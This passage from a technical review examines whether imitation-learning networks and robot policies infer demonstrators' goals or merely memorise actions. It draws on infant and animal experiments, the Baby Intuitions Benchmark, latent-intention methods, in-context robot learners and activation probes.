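Kieto proposes a test of recovery that he hasn't yet run. The car would start 1, 2 or 3 metres to either side of the lane, pointing straight ahead or turned by 15 or 30 degrees. The clone recovers if, within 5 seconds and without a collision, it gets within half a metre and 5 degrees of the lane and stays there for a second. The largest offsets are 12 times the sideways displacement and 10 times the change of heading in the clone's training data. He also proposes comparing clones whose training uses no starting displacement, the current displacement, or explicit recovery routes.

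A recovery rate that falls sharply just beyond the trained range would suggest that the clone was interpolating between recorded corrections. If the clone recovers about as well at 3 metres as at a quarter of a metre, it has probably learned a general rule rather than a narrow mapping. That wouldn't show that the rule involves a goal, since steering towards the points is a general rule too. Researchers would also need the autopilot's recovery rate from the same positions, because a car that is 3 metres off and turned by 30 degrees may hit a wall however well it is steered.

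The direction the student moves after a push is more informative, provided the push leaves the goal and the recorded path in different directions. Suppose a planner's path to A curves round a chair. A researcher sets the student down on the other side of the chair, where the way to A is clear and the recorded path is 2 metres to the left. A student that works out how to reach the goal should walk straight to A. One that has learned to rejoin the path, as Park and Lee's training encourages, should first go left. One that repeats the action from the nearest recorded position would walk alongside the path and miss A by about 2 metres. All three could score the same on the recordings, and all three might reach A after a small push off the path.

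Failed runs are useful for the same reason. If students pushed in many directions all end up at one wrong place, such as the spot where A used to stand, they are probably steering towards something. If they end up scattered, there is less reason to think so. The environment can also gather them in one place, as a slope gathers marbles, so researchers should repeat the pushes with random actions and with no actions. They should also give the student a reliable way of moving, such as a low-level controller that carries the robot to whatever position the student outputs. Otherwise a student that represents A's position exactly could still drift away from it because, like the student that lacked the sign of ξ, it mispredicts what its corrections do.

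## Tests that separate goal inference from memorised actions

A well-chosen push can create a diagnostic situation, where the action that the recordings suggest differs from the action that serves the goal. Psychologists studying infants and rats have found several other ways to make the two actions differ, and machine learning researchers have adapted some of them for neural networks.

### Four ways to separate a habit from a goal

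The simplest test is to swap two objects. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward in which infants of 5 and 9 months watched a hand repeatedly reach for a ball on the left and never for a bear on the right. Woodward then swapped the toys and compared how long the infants looked at a reach to the right, for the ball, and a reach to the left, for the bear. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so an infant who had memorised the movement should have looked longer at the reach to the right. The infants looked longer at the reach to the left, so they seem to have expected the hand to go for the ball.

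A swap shows which object an observer expects an agent to pursue, but not whether the observer can work out how the agent will get there. György Gergely and colleagues tested this in 1995 with 12-month-old infants, who watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a big circle. The obstacle was then removed, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. Both routes end at the big circle, so an observer who knows only the destination can't choose between them. An observer relying on a memorised mapping would expect the jump, while one who works out what serves the goal would expect the straight line, because it is shorter. The infants looked longer at the jump.

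Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) showed 14-month-old infants an adult switching on a lamp by touching it with her forehead, then let the infants try it themselves. Some infants saw the adult do this with her hands free, and others saw her do it while using both hands to hold a blanket around herself. A student that copies movements should use its forehead equally often in both groups, and one that aims only to turn on the light should use its hands in both. Of the infants who saw free hands, 69 per cent used their foreheads, compared with 21 per cent of those who saw occupied hands. The usual explanation is that infants who saw occupied hands took them to be the reason for the forehead touch, which didn't apply to the infants because their own hands were free. When the adult's hands were free, she presumably had some other reason to use her forehead. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020), a survey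 of common sense in humans and machines, takes infants' imitation as evidence that they evaluate an action's constraints instead of merely copying movements.

Markus Paulus and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in 2011. Infants have to put their hands on the table to lean forward, and the adult with free hands had hers on the table too. Infants could therefore reproduce her movement, but not the movement with the blanket. If that is right, the difference between the groups is weak evidence that infants considered the adult's reasons.

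In a 1981 experiment, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. They then made one kind unappealing by following it with an injection that made the rats ill. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food, because receiving the unappealing pellets during the test could have taught the rats to stop pressing. A rat that had only learned to press when it saw the lever should press as often as before. A rat that pressed to get the pellets should press less if those pellets had been paired with illness, and the rats did press less in that case. Adams found in 1982 that this result depends on the amount of practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the food lost its value, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing.

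The rats weren't imitating anyone, so to run the same test on an imitator, a researcher has to show it that the planner's objective has changed, for example with a clip in which the planner tastes A and throws it away. A mapping that doesn't use the clip would still predict that the planner walks to A.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues turned designs like these into one benchmark, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark or BIB, that both infants and machines can take. Its videos show simple shapes moving on a 10 by 10 grid. Each episode begins with eight familiarisation trials in which an agent behaves consistently, and then a test trial has one of two endings. The expected ending usually looks less like the earlier trials but makes sense given the agent's goal. The unexpected ending looks more like them but doesn't make sense. The episodes cover five questions:

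1. Does the agent want an object or a place? It goes to the same object eight times, always in roughly the same place. Then the objects trade places, and the agent goes either to its usual object or to the other one, which is now in the familiar place.
2. Does a preference belong to one agent? Either the familiar agent or a newcomer goes to the object that the familiar agent has always passed over. Only the familiar agent's choice is unexpected.
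3. Can a barrier put an object out of reach? The agent goes to the object it doesn't prefer, either when barriers enclose its favourite or when it could have reached both. Only the second case is unexpected.
4. Are some actions only means to an end? The agent fetches a key and uses it to remove a green barrier, then goes to an object. At test, the barrier may be missing, stand somewhere harmless, or enclose the object. Fetching the key is unexpected unless the barrier is in the way.
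5. Does the agent take an efficient route? After eight detours round a barrier, the barrier disappears or moves, and the agent takes either a short path or a needlessly long one. In another version, the agent made the same detours during familiarisation with nothing in its way, and an observer should have no firm expectation about what it will do next.

The test set has 1,000 pairs of endings for each question. The training set has 28,000 episodes of four simpler kinds, all with expected endings. An agent travels to a single object, chooses consistently between two objects right beside it, is replaced by a new agent partway through, or starts inside a green barrier with the key. To pass the object-swap test, a network therefore has to combine what it learned about travelling in one kind of episode with what it learned about preferences in another. Clones did better on a similar benchmark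 called AGENT, where the training and test episodes differ less.

### How clones and infants did

Gandhi and colleagues trained two behavioural clones and a model that predicts the next video frame. All three compress the familiarisation trials into a short summary of the agent and combine it with the current frame to predict what comes next. The simpler clone receives a sample of individual situation-action pairs, while the other clone and the video model process each trial in order. A model passes a test item if its largest single-step error is higher for the unexpected ending than for the expected one, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

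Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed BIB videos over video calls to 58 infants aged 11 months, 32 of whom completed every task. The infants' column below shows whether they looked reliably longer at the unexpected ending. The other columns give the percentage of pairs that each network passed.

| Test | Infants looked longer? | Clone, separate pairs | Clone, in order | Video model |
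|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped | Yes | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| New agent | No | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Object out of reach | No | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Old route now inefficient | Yes | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 |
| Agent that was always inefficient | No | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| Key and barrier, average | No | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 |
| Key, when the barrier blocks the object | Not tested separately | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

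The simpler clone's 26.3 per cent on the object swap is more informative than a score near 50. In about three quarters of the pairs, its prediction error was smaller when the agent returned to the old place than when the agent followed its object. The clone behaved like the "go left" student in the room, even though the agents in its training data chose objects regardless of where the objects were. The other two networks predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object in about 70 per cent of trials. This rule scores at chance because the benchmark doesn't consistently put the preferred object nearer or farther away.

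All three networks passed Gergely's test. They expected an agent to take the short route once a barrier was gone, which they could not get from a memorised path alone. But every agent in the training data takes an efficient route, so a network can pass by expecting the same of everyone. The results for inefficient agents suggest that the networks did something like this, since two of the three made about the same error whether or not the agent had a history of pointless detours.

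The networks imitated well by the usual measure. Stojnić and colleagues report that the networks' error on held-out training episodes was about 0.8 per cent of the largest possible error. They therefore achieved low error in situations like the recorded ones without learning the planner's goal, though they were small and learned from a narrow world. A fourth student, also rewarded for being close to the agent's goal, passed only 45.7 per cent of the object swaps, so information about the objective during training did not help.

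The infants are a weaker benchmark for the networks than one might expect. They looked longer at the unexpected ending in only two of the six tasks, and on the object swap the result was barely significant (p = 0.049), although a smaller first experiment had found the same (p = 0.040). When Stojnić and colleagues put looking times and network errors on a common scale, a hypothetical observer with no expectations matched the infants more closely than any network did. They conclude that infants expect even previously inefficient agents to act efficiently. But that conclusion rests on failing to find a difference between two tasks, and in the task with the inefficient agent the infants did not look reliably longer at the inefficient ending (p = 0.119).

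### A model with goals built in

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) takes the opposite approach, using a model designed around inverse planning. The model assumes that each agent has a preference among objects and a level of efficiency, and it updates its beliefs about both after every trial. Efficiency works like β in the earlier inverse-planning formula.

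Suppose the model starts by treating every possible strength of an agent's preference between two objects, A and B, as equally likely. After seeing the agent go to A eight times, it gives A a probability of 0.9 on the next trip. If the agent then goes to B, the model has to raise the probability of B from 0.1 to nearly 1, a shift of about 0.9. Another trip to A would have caused a shift of about 0.1. For an agent the model hasn't seen before, both objects start at 0.5, so the shift is about 0.5 whichever one the agent chooses. The model also measures how far its belief about the agent's efficiency moves and how badly it predicted what it saw. It turns the three numbers into plausibility ratings and multiplies them.

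The model scored between 94.9 and 99.7 per cent on every test, but Tan and colleagues gave it a lot of help. It receives the identity and position of every object instead of images, and it already knows how keys and barriers work. An explicit rule excludes objects the agent can't reach, and the researchers tuned the model's ratings on synthetic episodes. They say a version that extracts the objects from 3D scenes did about as well. The model's success shows that inverse planning can solve the benchmark, so the networks' low scores don't come from impossible questions. It can't show that a student would learn inverse planning from prediction alone, because the researchers built the goals into the model.

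### Later networks

Hein and Diepold (*Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, 2023) trained a transformer only to predict an agent's next position and the next video frame. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (*Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, 2024) trained a network to predict the next position from a graph that lists each object and its spatial relations to the others. They left the Bayesian model out of their comparison because it makes strong assumptions and uses a different scoring method. Its scores are listed here for reference.

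| Test | Bayesian model | Video transformer | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped | 99.7 | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| New agent | 99.2 | 49.2 | 74.9 |
| Object out of reach | 99.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Old route now inefficient | 94.9 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| Agent that was always inefficient | 96.6 | 34.1 | 85.7 |
| Key and barrier, average | 98.5 | 84.7 | 71.5 |
| Key, when the barrier blocks the object | 99.7 | 64.2 | 83.5 |

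The transformer's 80.8 per cent on the object swap is the best evidence here for the goal account. The network had no built-in goal or inverse planner, yet it usually expected the agent to follow its object to the new place. But it may have learned a quite simple rule, such as "agents go to whatever an agent touched last". That would explain why it did almost as well after one familiarisation trial as after eight, and why in about half the cases the part of a trial that mattered most was in the last two frames, when the agent reaches its object. It would also explain why the network scored at chance with a new agent, because the rule ignores which agent did the touching.

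The graph network's results are harder to interpret. It scored 74.9 per cent when a newcomer appeared, which Bortoletto and colleagues take as evidence that it can attach preferences to particular agents. But it scored at chance on the object swap, which only requires knowing what one agent prefers. It may learn preferences when objects appear in varied places, as in the newcomer test, but not when object and place go together. Or it may make smaller errors about newcomers for some other reason.

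These seem to be the latest published scores on the benchmark. Treger and Ullman (2025, revised March 2026) mention no newer model for it in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*. No trained network has done well on all the tests, and both later networks did worse than the 2021 baselines on at least one.

Treger and Ullman ran their own object-swap test on 200 adults and eight general-purpose models that accept video and text. In half of the videos, a person or animal goes to one of two objects, the objects trade places, and the observer chooses between two pictures of what happens next. In the other half, a pendulum pushes something like a ball towards one of the objects, and the right answer is that it will take the same path again. Adults were right 75 per cent of the time about people and animals and 81 per cent of the time about the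 pushed items.

Among the newer models, Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 85 on one half of the test and 88 on the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro 63 and 90, GPT-5.2 84 and 58, and Claude Opus 4.6 37 and 94. A rule that always repeats the path would score 0 and 100, and one that always follows the object would score 100 and 0. Claude Opus 4.6 leans towards repeating the path and GPT-5.2 towards following the object, so either could have looked excellent on one half alone. Companies have since released newer models. Many texts also describe Woodward's experiment, so a model may know the answer from reading about it.

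### What passing and failing leave open

A student can pass a diagnostic test by using a better shortcut, as in the test with an object out of reach. A network that has not learned which object the agent prefers divides its prediction between the two when both are within reach. When barriers enclose one, it can predict only the other, so its error is smaller in the expected ending and it passes. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the video model did this. Hein and Diepold's transformer behaved similarly, with more spread-out predictions when both objects were accessible.

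Shortcuts also explain much of the success with the key. "Go straight to the object" scores nearly 100 per cent when there is no barrier, but about 50 when the agent sometimes needs the key. The transformer averaged 84.7, but in 47 per cent of cases it gave some probability to the agent reaching the key on its first step, even though the key was usually far away. In its training episodes, the key had always been right beside the agent. It also often predicted that the barrier would vanish near the end of an episode, although nobody had used the key.

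A student can also fail these tests even if it represents the goal. When Gandhi and colleagues showed their video model the same episodes in 3D, its score for the old, inefficient route fell from 99.2 to 66.3 per cent. The agents' goals were the same, but the images were harder to predict. In 27.9 per cent of cases, Hein and Diepold's transformer drew the familiar agent where the newcomer should have been, so those cases can't be used to test whether it would give the two agents different goals.

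The infants' failures should also be interpreted cautiously. Stojnić and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found 12-month-olds could understand tools they knew or had handled, whereas the key in BIB was new to the infants. The null result is therefore weak evidence that 11-month-olds have no idea of means and ends.

A network's training also affects how well it does on these tests. Treger and Ullman trained a network on sequences that showed whether an actor moved by itself. This determined whether the actor would follow an object or repeat a path. The network predicted the next move correctly about 60 per cent of the time with 640 examples and about 85 per cent with the largest dataset. A second network, which learned to tell self-moving actors from others before it learned to predict, was nearly perfect on a small dataset. A researcher who had tested only the first network on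 the small dataset would have underestimated what this kind of network can learn.

Students that act can also fail because they lack control skills, as clones do when they drift. Robots have the same problem when someone shows them a new goal.

Finally, BIB measures how well a network anticipates somebody else's action. An infant can look longer at a hand reaching for the bear without wanting the ball. The lamp and lever experiments avoid this problem by measuring what the subject itself does. BIB's scoring is also lenient, since a network passes if its error is smaller on the expected ending than on the unexpected one, even if it predicted a third outcome that never happens. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), which studies robots that must pick up people's unstated preferences, tests separately whether a model recovers the right preference from demonstrations and whether it plans well when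 told the preference.

### A checklist for a sound test

1. Name the goal and the rival rules before testing. For an object swap, the rivals include "same direction", "same place", "nearest object" and "whatever the agent touched last". Look for situations in which the goal recommends something different from each of them.
2. Keep those situations out of the training data, but make sure the student has met every part of them. BIB's test episodes combine elements that its training episodes show separately.
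3. Run a nearest-neighbour copier as a baseline. It finds the recorded situation most like the test situation and repeats the planner's action there. In the swapped room, it walks left if it compares whole pictures, but it walks to A if it compares positions relative to A. Researchers should therefore try several measures of similarity, including distance between the student's own activations. If the student does no better than the copier, the test is no reason to credit it with a goal. Gandhi and colleagues' baselines don't include a copier.
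4. Add situations that are equally new but in which the familiar action still serves the goal, such as the original room in 3D. If a student fails there too, its failure in the swapped room may come from poor vision or movement.
5. Include cases where the inference should not carry over, such as a newcomer or a ball that a pendulum pushes.
6. Estimate the best possible score. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), even a Bayesian planner with a good model of how the agents move named the right goal only 34.8 per cent of the time after seeing half of a path, and 67.7 per cent after seeing 90 per cent.
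7. Publish the score for each subtest and the direction of the errors. An average can hide a test that the student always fails, and a score far below chance can identify the rule it uses.
8. Give no feedback during the test, as Adams and Dickinson did by withholding the pellets, so that the student can't learn the answer there.
9. Let the student act as well as predict, and tell it the goal in some trials to find out whether it can pursue one. With a language model, researchers can also hold the recorded actions fixed and change only the stated reason for them.
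10. Vary the layouts and train several copies of the student. A student that guesses between two objects gets at least 15 out of 20 trials right only about 2 per cent of the time. But if all 20 trials are the same swap with different colours, a student with a single fixed rule will probably get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong, so they count for little more than one trial.

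## Students trained on demonstrations with several goals

In the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a network is shown one agent at a time and has eight trials to infer that agent's goal. Recordings from everyday life aren't sorted this way. A year of driving recordings mixes trips to work with trips to the shops, usually without labels. Unless the view from the car reveals the destination, a student can predict such recordings optimally only by inferring the goal from the driver's past actions, as in the corridor with two goals.

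### Averaging the goals or picking one

Suppose half the recordings show a robot arm reaching for a target 30 degrees to its left, and the other half for one 30 degrees to its right. A student trained with squared error to output a single direction does best by outputting the average, which is straight ahead, so it reaches neither target. A student that outputs a probability for each direction can give each side 0.5. It will then reach one of the targets, because once the arm has moved a few steps to the left, every recording that passes through that position continues left, and the same holds on the right. But which target it reaches is random, and a user can't choose between them.

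Generative adversarial imitation learning, a method from 2016, trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the student's actions from the expert's. The student earns a reward when the discriminator classifies its action as the expert's. Students trained this way often settle on one goal. In *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017) trained a student on recordings of a simulated arm reaching for two targets, and it learned to reach only one. They had shuffled the recorded situations and actions, so the student couldn't use the order of the steps. With recordings of a two-legged robot running forwards, running backwards and jumping, the student only jumped. Its actions all resembled something the expert had done, which may be why the reward did little to push it towards the other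 two skills.

In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) used recordings of people in a driving simulator overtaking another car on the left or on the right. The adversarial student mixed the two manoeuvres, overtaking on the right and then swerving suddenly to the left. Li and colleagues think this happened because the discriminator scores each pair of situation and action separately, so it doesn't penalise a run that joins pieces of two manoeuvres.

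### A hidden variable for the intention

Both groups found much the same remedy. The computer draws a number at random, called the latent intention, and gives it to the student as an extra input. Nothing in the recordings says what the number stands for. A third network tries to guess the number from the student's situation and action, and the student earns more when the guess is good. In Hausman and colleagues' version, leaving out a term that keeps the student's behaviour varied, the reward for action a in situation s with intention i is

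log D(s, a) + λ log p(i | s, a)

D is the discriminator's probability that the action is the expert's, p is the third network's probability for the right intention, and λ is the weight on the second term. Suppose there are two equally likely intentions. If the student behaves the same way under both, p can't average more than 0.5, and the second term averages −0.69λ or less per step. If the student goes left under one intention and right under the other, p approaches 1 and the second term approaches 0.

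With this extra term, the arm reached both targets, one for each value of the intention. With four targets and four values, it reached all four. Hausman and colleagues also tried an intention that could be any number between −1 and 1, so researchers don't have to fix the number of goals in advance. This version separated two targets but found only two out of four. In Li and colleagues' overtaking task, the guessing network sorted 81.9 per cent of the recorded situations and actions correctly into left and right without any labels. A standard clustering method sorted 55.4 per cent correctly, and a convolutional network trained as a classifier sorted 90.8 per cent.

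The latent intention is a goal variable, since changing it changes which target the arm goes to. But the researchers designed it in, chose how many values it could take and, in Li and colleagues' case, assumed they knew how common each value was. The reward also favours any difference in behaviour that the third network can detect, whether or not the goals differ. When Hausman and colleagues gave a student two intentions but recordings of only one target, it learned to reach that target by two different routes. Likewise, drivers who overtake on the left have the same goal as drivers who overtake on the right. So a student that has separated its recordings into groups hasn't necessarily separated them by goal. It also has no value of the latent intention for a target that none of the recordings showed.

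A more recent approach groups the demonstrations by hidden reward function and learns a separate policy for each group. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) found that this approach predicted the choices of people using a tutoring program better than the other methods tested. Letting a person's reward function change during a demonstration further improved the learned policies on educational and hospital data.

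### Working out the task from context

Other researchers trained networks to identify the task from recent observations, with no separate variable for it. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network on the behaviour of agents in small grid worlds, where each agent had its own preferences among coloured objects. The network compressed an agent's past episodes into a summary and predicted what the agent would do in a new layout. A single past episode could be enough to predict which object the agent would go for. The network only made predictions, and it was tested on agents from the same kind of population as the training agents.

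In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer to predict the actions in records of another program's whole learning process, from its first attempts to competence. On a new task, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next while its weights stayed fixed. In 2023, Jonathan Lee and colleagues introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns to predict the best action in a situation after reading a sample of interactions with the same task. They showed that, under certain assumptions, it behaves like a learner that draws one possible task from its belief state and acts as if that task were the real one.

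Both groups tested whether a student could find an invisible goal square in a dark room, where it sees only its own position and receives a reward when it reaches the goal. Both students could find squares that had not been goals in training, so training on action prediction can produce something that works like goal inference. But these students had easier conditions than an ordinary clone. Their context includes rewards, which show when they have reached the goal, and someone who only watches a planner gets no such signal. The new goals were also squares in the same room as the old ones, so the student needed only a new value of a variable it had already learned to use.

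### One scene and three demonstrations

In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2026) used simulated robots to test whether changing only the demonstration changes the goal that a student pursues. The scene allowed three tasks: opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a cabinet and putting the bowl on a plate. The starting images were identical for all three. In each run, the student saw one demonstration and then acted. Each student did 180 runs, which paired three demonstrations of each task with 20 starting states. The software also checked in every run whether the robot completed any of seven other goals from the same suite of tasks.

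Three of the students had trained on recordings of those seven other goals, each time with a demonstration in their context. ICRT predicts the next items in a sequence of observations and actions. ICLR (Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues, *ICLR* 2026) also predicts the path of the robot's gripper through the camera image. ContextFlow starts from an existing general-purpose robot model and received a written instruction as well as the demonstration.

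Two more students, VINN and R&P, don't train a policy. R&P finds the moment in the demonstration that looks most like the current camera image and copies the action taken then. VINN averages the actions from the ten most similar moments.

Xu and colleagues' own student, TabAct, turns the demonstration into a table. Each row describes one moment using compressed camera images and readings of the arm's position, and is labelled with the next eight actions. A general model for numerical tables, which had never trained on robot data, predicts the eight actions for the current moment. The robot carries them out, takes new images and readings, and repeats the process.

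| Student | Success when shown a training task (%) | Success when shown one of the three new tasks (%) | Completed a training goal instead of the new one (runs out of 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabAct | Not tested | 75.6 | 0 |
| R&P | Not tested | 48.3 | 0 |
| VINN | Not tested | 7.2 | 0 |
| ContextFlow | 90.0 | 4.4 | 87 |
| ICRT | 87.1 | 0.6 | 27 |
| ICLR | 85.7 | 0.0 | 5 |

TabAct's behaviour clearly depends on the demonstration, because nothing else told it which task to do. This doesn't show that it infers the goal, since TabAct fits a new state-action mapping to each demonstration. R&P, which only copies recorded actions, succeeded in nearly half of its runs. In a larger test of the same three tasks, Xu and colleagues kept TabAct's inputs but replaced the tabular model with a nearest-neighbour rule. Success fell from 75.6 to 34.0 per cent, so the tabular model is much better at interpolating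 between recorded moments. That result is compatible with TabAct learning a state-action mapping without inferring the goal.

Nguyen and colleagues observe that in LIBERO, the benchmark that contains these tasks, objects stand in nearly the same positions in training and testing. A robot will therefore often succeed by following the demonstrated movement with small adjustments. The experiment includes no test like the swapped room, such as a run in which the plate and the stove trade places after the demonstration.

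### Known goals and new ones

When shown a demonstration of a training task, the three students with robot training succeeded in 85.7 to 90.0 per cent of runs, starting from the same states as before. A student that picked one of the seven tasks at random would succeed about 14 per cent of the time, so these students do use the demonstration or, in ContextFlow's case, perhaps the instruction. But when they were shown a new task, they almost never did it. ContextFlow completed one of its training goals in 87 of the 180 runs. In one run, it saw a demonstration of opening the drawer and put a wine bottle on a rack. ICRT saw a demonstration of putting the bowl on the plate and put the bowl on the stove.

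The corridor shows why a student might do this even if it infers goals well. Suppose the student's recordings contained only planners who wanted A, at the left end, or B, at the right end. A new planner wants C, a bench two steps left of the start. After the planner takes two steps left, the student gives A a probability of 0.988 and expects the planner to walk past the bench. Because C started with a probability of zero, it stays at zero under Bayes' rule, however long the student watches.

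ContextFlow's errors could come from inferring the goal from a fixed list, or from simply matching the demonstration to the most similar of seven familiar ones and performing that task. These results can't show which, because either method would do well on the training tasks. Choosing the wrong known goal doesn't explain most of the other students' failures. ICLR completed a training goal in only 5 of its 180 runs and usually achieved nothing.

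Nguyen and colleagues' own results for ICLR are much better. They trained it on 825 recordings of 15 tasks on a real robot, and made sure that several tasks were possible from each starting position, so that a student couldn't tell what to do from the scene alone. The test tasks were new combinations, such as poking a toy hippo or putting a tomato in a grey bowl, and each run used one demonstration of the task. ICLR succeeded in 71.7 per cent of the poking tasks, compared with 48.3 per cent for ICRT. In the pick-and-place tasks, where picking up the right object earned half a point, ICLR scored 60.0 and ICRT 22.5.

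Three of the test objects, a monkey, a lion and a potato, did not appear in the training recordings. ICLR poked them in 70 per cent of runs, against 73 per cent for objects it had seen. It succeeded at placing in 53 per cent of runs with new objects and 67 per cent with familiar ones. With 30 runs in each group, neither difference is conclusive. A goal such as "poke the lion" has a familiar form with a new object in it, like a new square in the dark room. ICLR seems to have learned to identify the object from the demonstration.

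Several differences could explain why the same method scored zero in Xu and colleagues' experiment. One is the variety of the training goals. In a simulated test, Nguyen and colleagues trained on 75 tasks instead of seven and tested on 15 others. One version of ICLR succeeded in 60.2 per cent of the kitchen runs. But variety alone wasn't enough, because ICRT trained on the same 75 tasks and succeeded in only 0.9 per cent of the kitchen runs.

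ICLR differs from ICRT mainly in that it also learns to predict five points along the gripper's path from the present to the end of the recording. ICRT predicts only the next few actions. Early in a recording, those actions may be much the same for several goals, as they were for the planner walking towards the fork, but the end of the path usually differs. The kitchen version of ICLR that did best was trained to predict the path but skipped that step during the test, while the version that predicted it every time succeeded in only 20.0 per cent of runs. So in simulation the benefit came from training on the path. On the real robot, predicting the path during the test also helped.

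The predicted path also distinguishes two kinds of failure that look the same in a success rate. Nguyen and colleagues examined 20 failed runs each of a placing task and a poking task. The path led to the wrong object or container in 40 per cent of the placing failures and 45 per cent of the poking failures. In the rest, the path was right but the robot carried it out badly.

### Imitators built to infer a goal

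Some researchers build goal inference into the imitator instead of hoping that it emerges. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) do this in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* because one sequence of actions can serve many tasks. Their system watches one to three demonstrations and reconstructs the scene as a set of objects. A vision-language model then proposes short programs that might express the demonstrator's goal, such as putting the utensils upright in the pot in order of size. For each program, a planner estimates how sensible the demonstrated actions would have been if that were the true goal, and the vision-language model uses these estimates to propose better programs. In a new scene, the robot runs the best program, and the planner works out the new movements.

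This is inverse planning with programs in place of a list of goals. Suppose the demonstrator puts in a long spatula and then a short brush. "Longest first" and "spatula first" explain this equally well, and only a demonstration with a brush longer than the spatula would show which is right. Until then, the planner scores both the same, so the choice depends on which one the vision-language model rates as more plausible.

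Zandonati and colleagues compared their system with others that also plan with a vision-language model but don't check how rational the demonstration would be under each explanation. In layouts and with objects that differed substantially from those in the demonstrations, their system succeeded more often, by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three. This is good evidence that asking which goal makes the actions sensible helps a robot to generalise. But the system learns no new movements, and the researchers had to supply a planner that already knows how to pick up, move and place things, a vocabulary of relations such as "in" and "on", and a model trained on a great deal of human data. The system also relies on the assumption that the demonstrator is roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't justify.

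Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, train a learner in a simulator without human data, demonstrations, rewards or a list of tasks. The learner repeatedly picks a state it has rarely visited and practises reaching it. Since each run has a known target, the learner can also train a network to infer a run's goal. When it later sees a single demonstration, it infers the demonstrator's goal and uses its practised skills to reach it.

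Naming the goal is harder than finding where the demonstrator spent the most time, because some states are on the way to everything. Wantlin and colleagues use a form of Bayes' rule that allows for this:

P(g | demonstration) ∝ P(g) × exp(R_g) / Z_g

R_g is the total reward that the demonstration would earn if the goal were g, and Z_g is, up to a constant, the average of exp(R_g) over all possible paths. Suppose a demonstrator walks through a hall to a cupboard, and exp(R) is 20 for the hall and 7 for the cupboard. Nearly every path goes through the hall, so the average of exp(R) over all paths is 18 for the hall but only 1.2 for the cupboard. Dividing exp(R) by these averages gives 1.1 for the hall and 5.8 for the cupboard. With equal priors, the probability that the demonstrator wanted the cupboard is then 0.84, whereas without the division it would be 0.26. Wantlin and colleagues prove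 that their method identifies goals correctly in this sense, and that an earlier method without the division can get them wrong.

In every environment they tested, a copier that repeated the action from the most similar moment of the demonstration earned less of the expert's reward than their learner did. This comparison favours goal inference more clearly than TabAct's results do, because this learner goes to the goal by its own route. But in most tests the experts were programs trained to reach goal states, so they closely fitted the learner's assumptions.

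The learner also needs a simulator to practise in, and it can infer only goals that are states of that simulator. To imitate simulated ants rewarded for running, jumping or flipping, Wantlin and colleagues defined a goal by the position and velocity of the ant's body. They therefore had to decide, before the learner saw any demonstrations, that an expert's goal might involve speed.

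## Goals and skill levels decoded from imitators' activations

Hausman and colleagues gave their student an input for intention, so they knew where the intention was represented. An ordinary student has no such input, so if it has a goal variable, researchers have to use probes to find it among hundreds of activations, then use interventions to test whether the student's predictions depend on it. Both methods can give misleading results.

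### What a probe can show

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and converts it into a probability for each label, such as "the goal is A". Researchers run the student on recordings with known labels, fit the weights on some of them, and score the probe on the rest. A high score shows that the activations contain information about the label that a weighted sum can extract.

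Sometimes the probe itself infers the goal by adding up activations. Suppose a student in the two-goal corridor only copies the planner's steps into its activations, with +1 for left and −1 for right. A probe that gives each step a weight of ln 9, about 2.2, computes the log odds of A. After left, left, right, the total is 2.2, so the odds are 9 to 1 and the probe gives A the correct probability of 0.9, even though the student never computed it.

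To check for this, researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights. If a random network passes the steps along, the probe in the corridor would score just as well on it, so the score would not be evidence that training taught the student anything about goals.

A low probe score can also mislead, because the activations may encode the information in terms the researcher hasn't tried. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, describes an example from a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Li's group could read the board from the activations with a more complex probe but not with a linear one. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe works if pieces are labeled "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Similarly, a student could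 store "the object the planner has been approaching" while a researcher probes for "the red object".

### Information that a student doesn't use

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested robot policies that take a written instruction. In many robot datasets, each scene always appears with the same task, so a policy can ignore the instruction and still imitate well. Jiang and colleagues kept the scene unchanged but asked for a different visible object. In simulation, the four policies went for the usual object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials and for the requested one in 0.5 to 13.0 per cent. Probes on two of these policies nevertheless identified the requested object almost perfectly.
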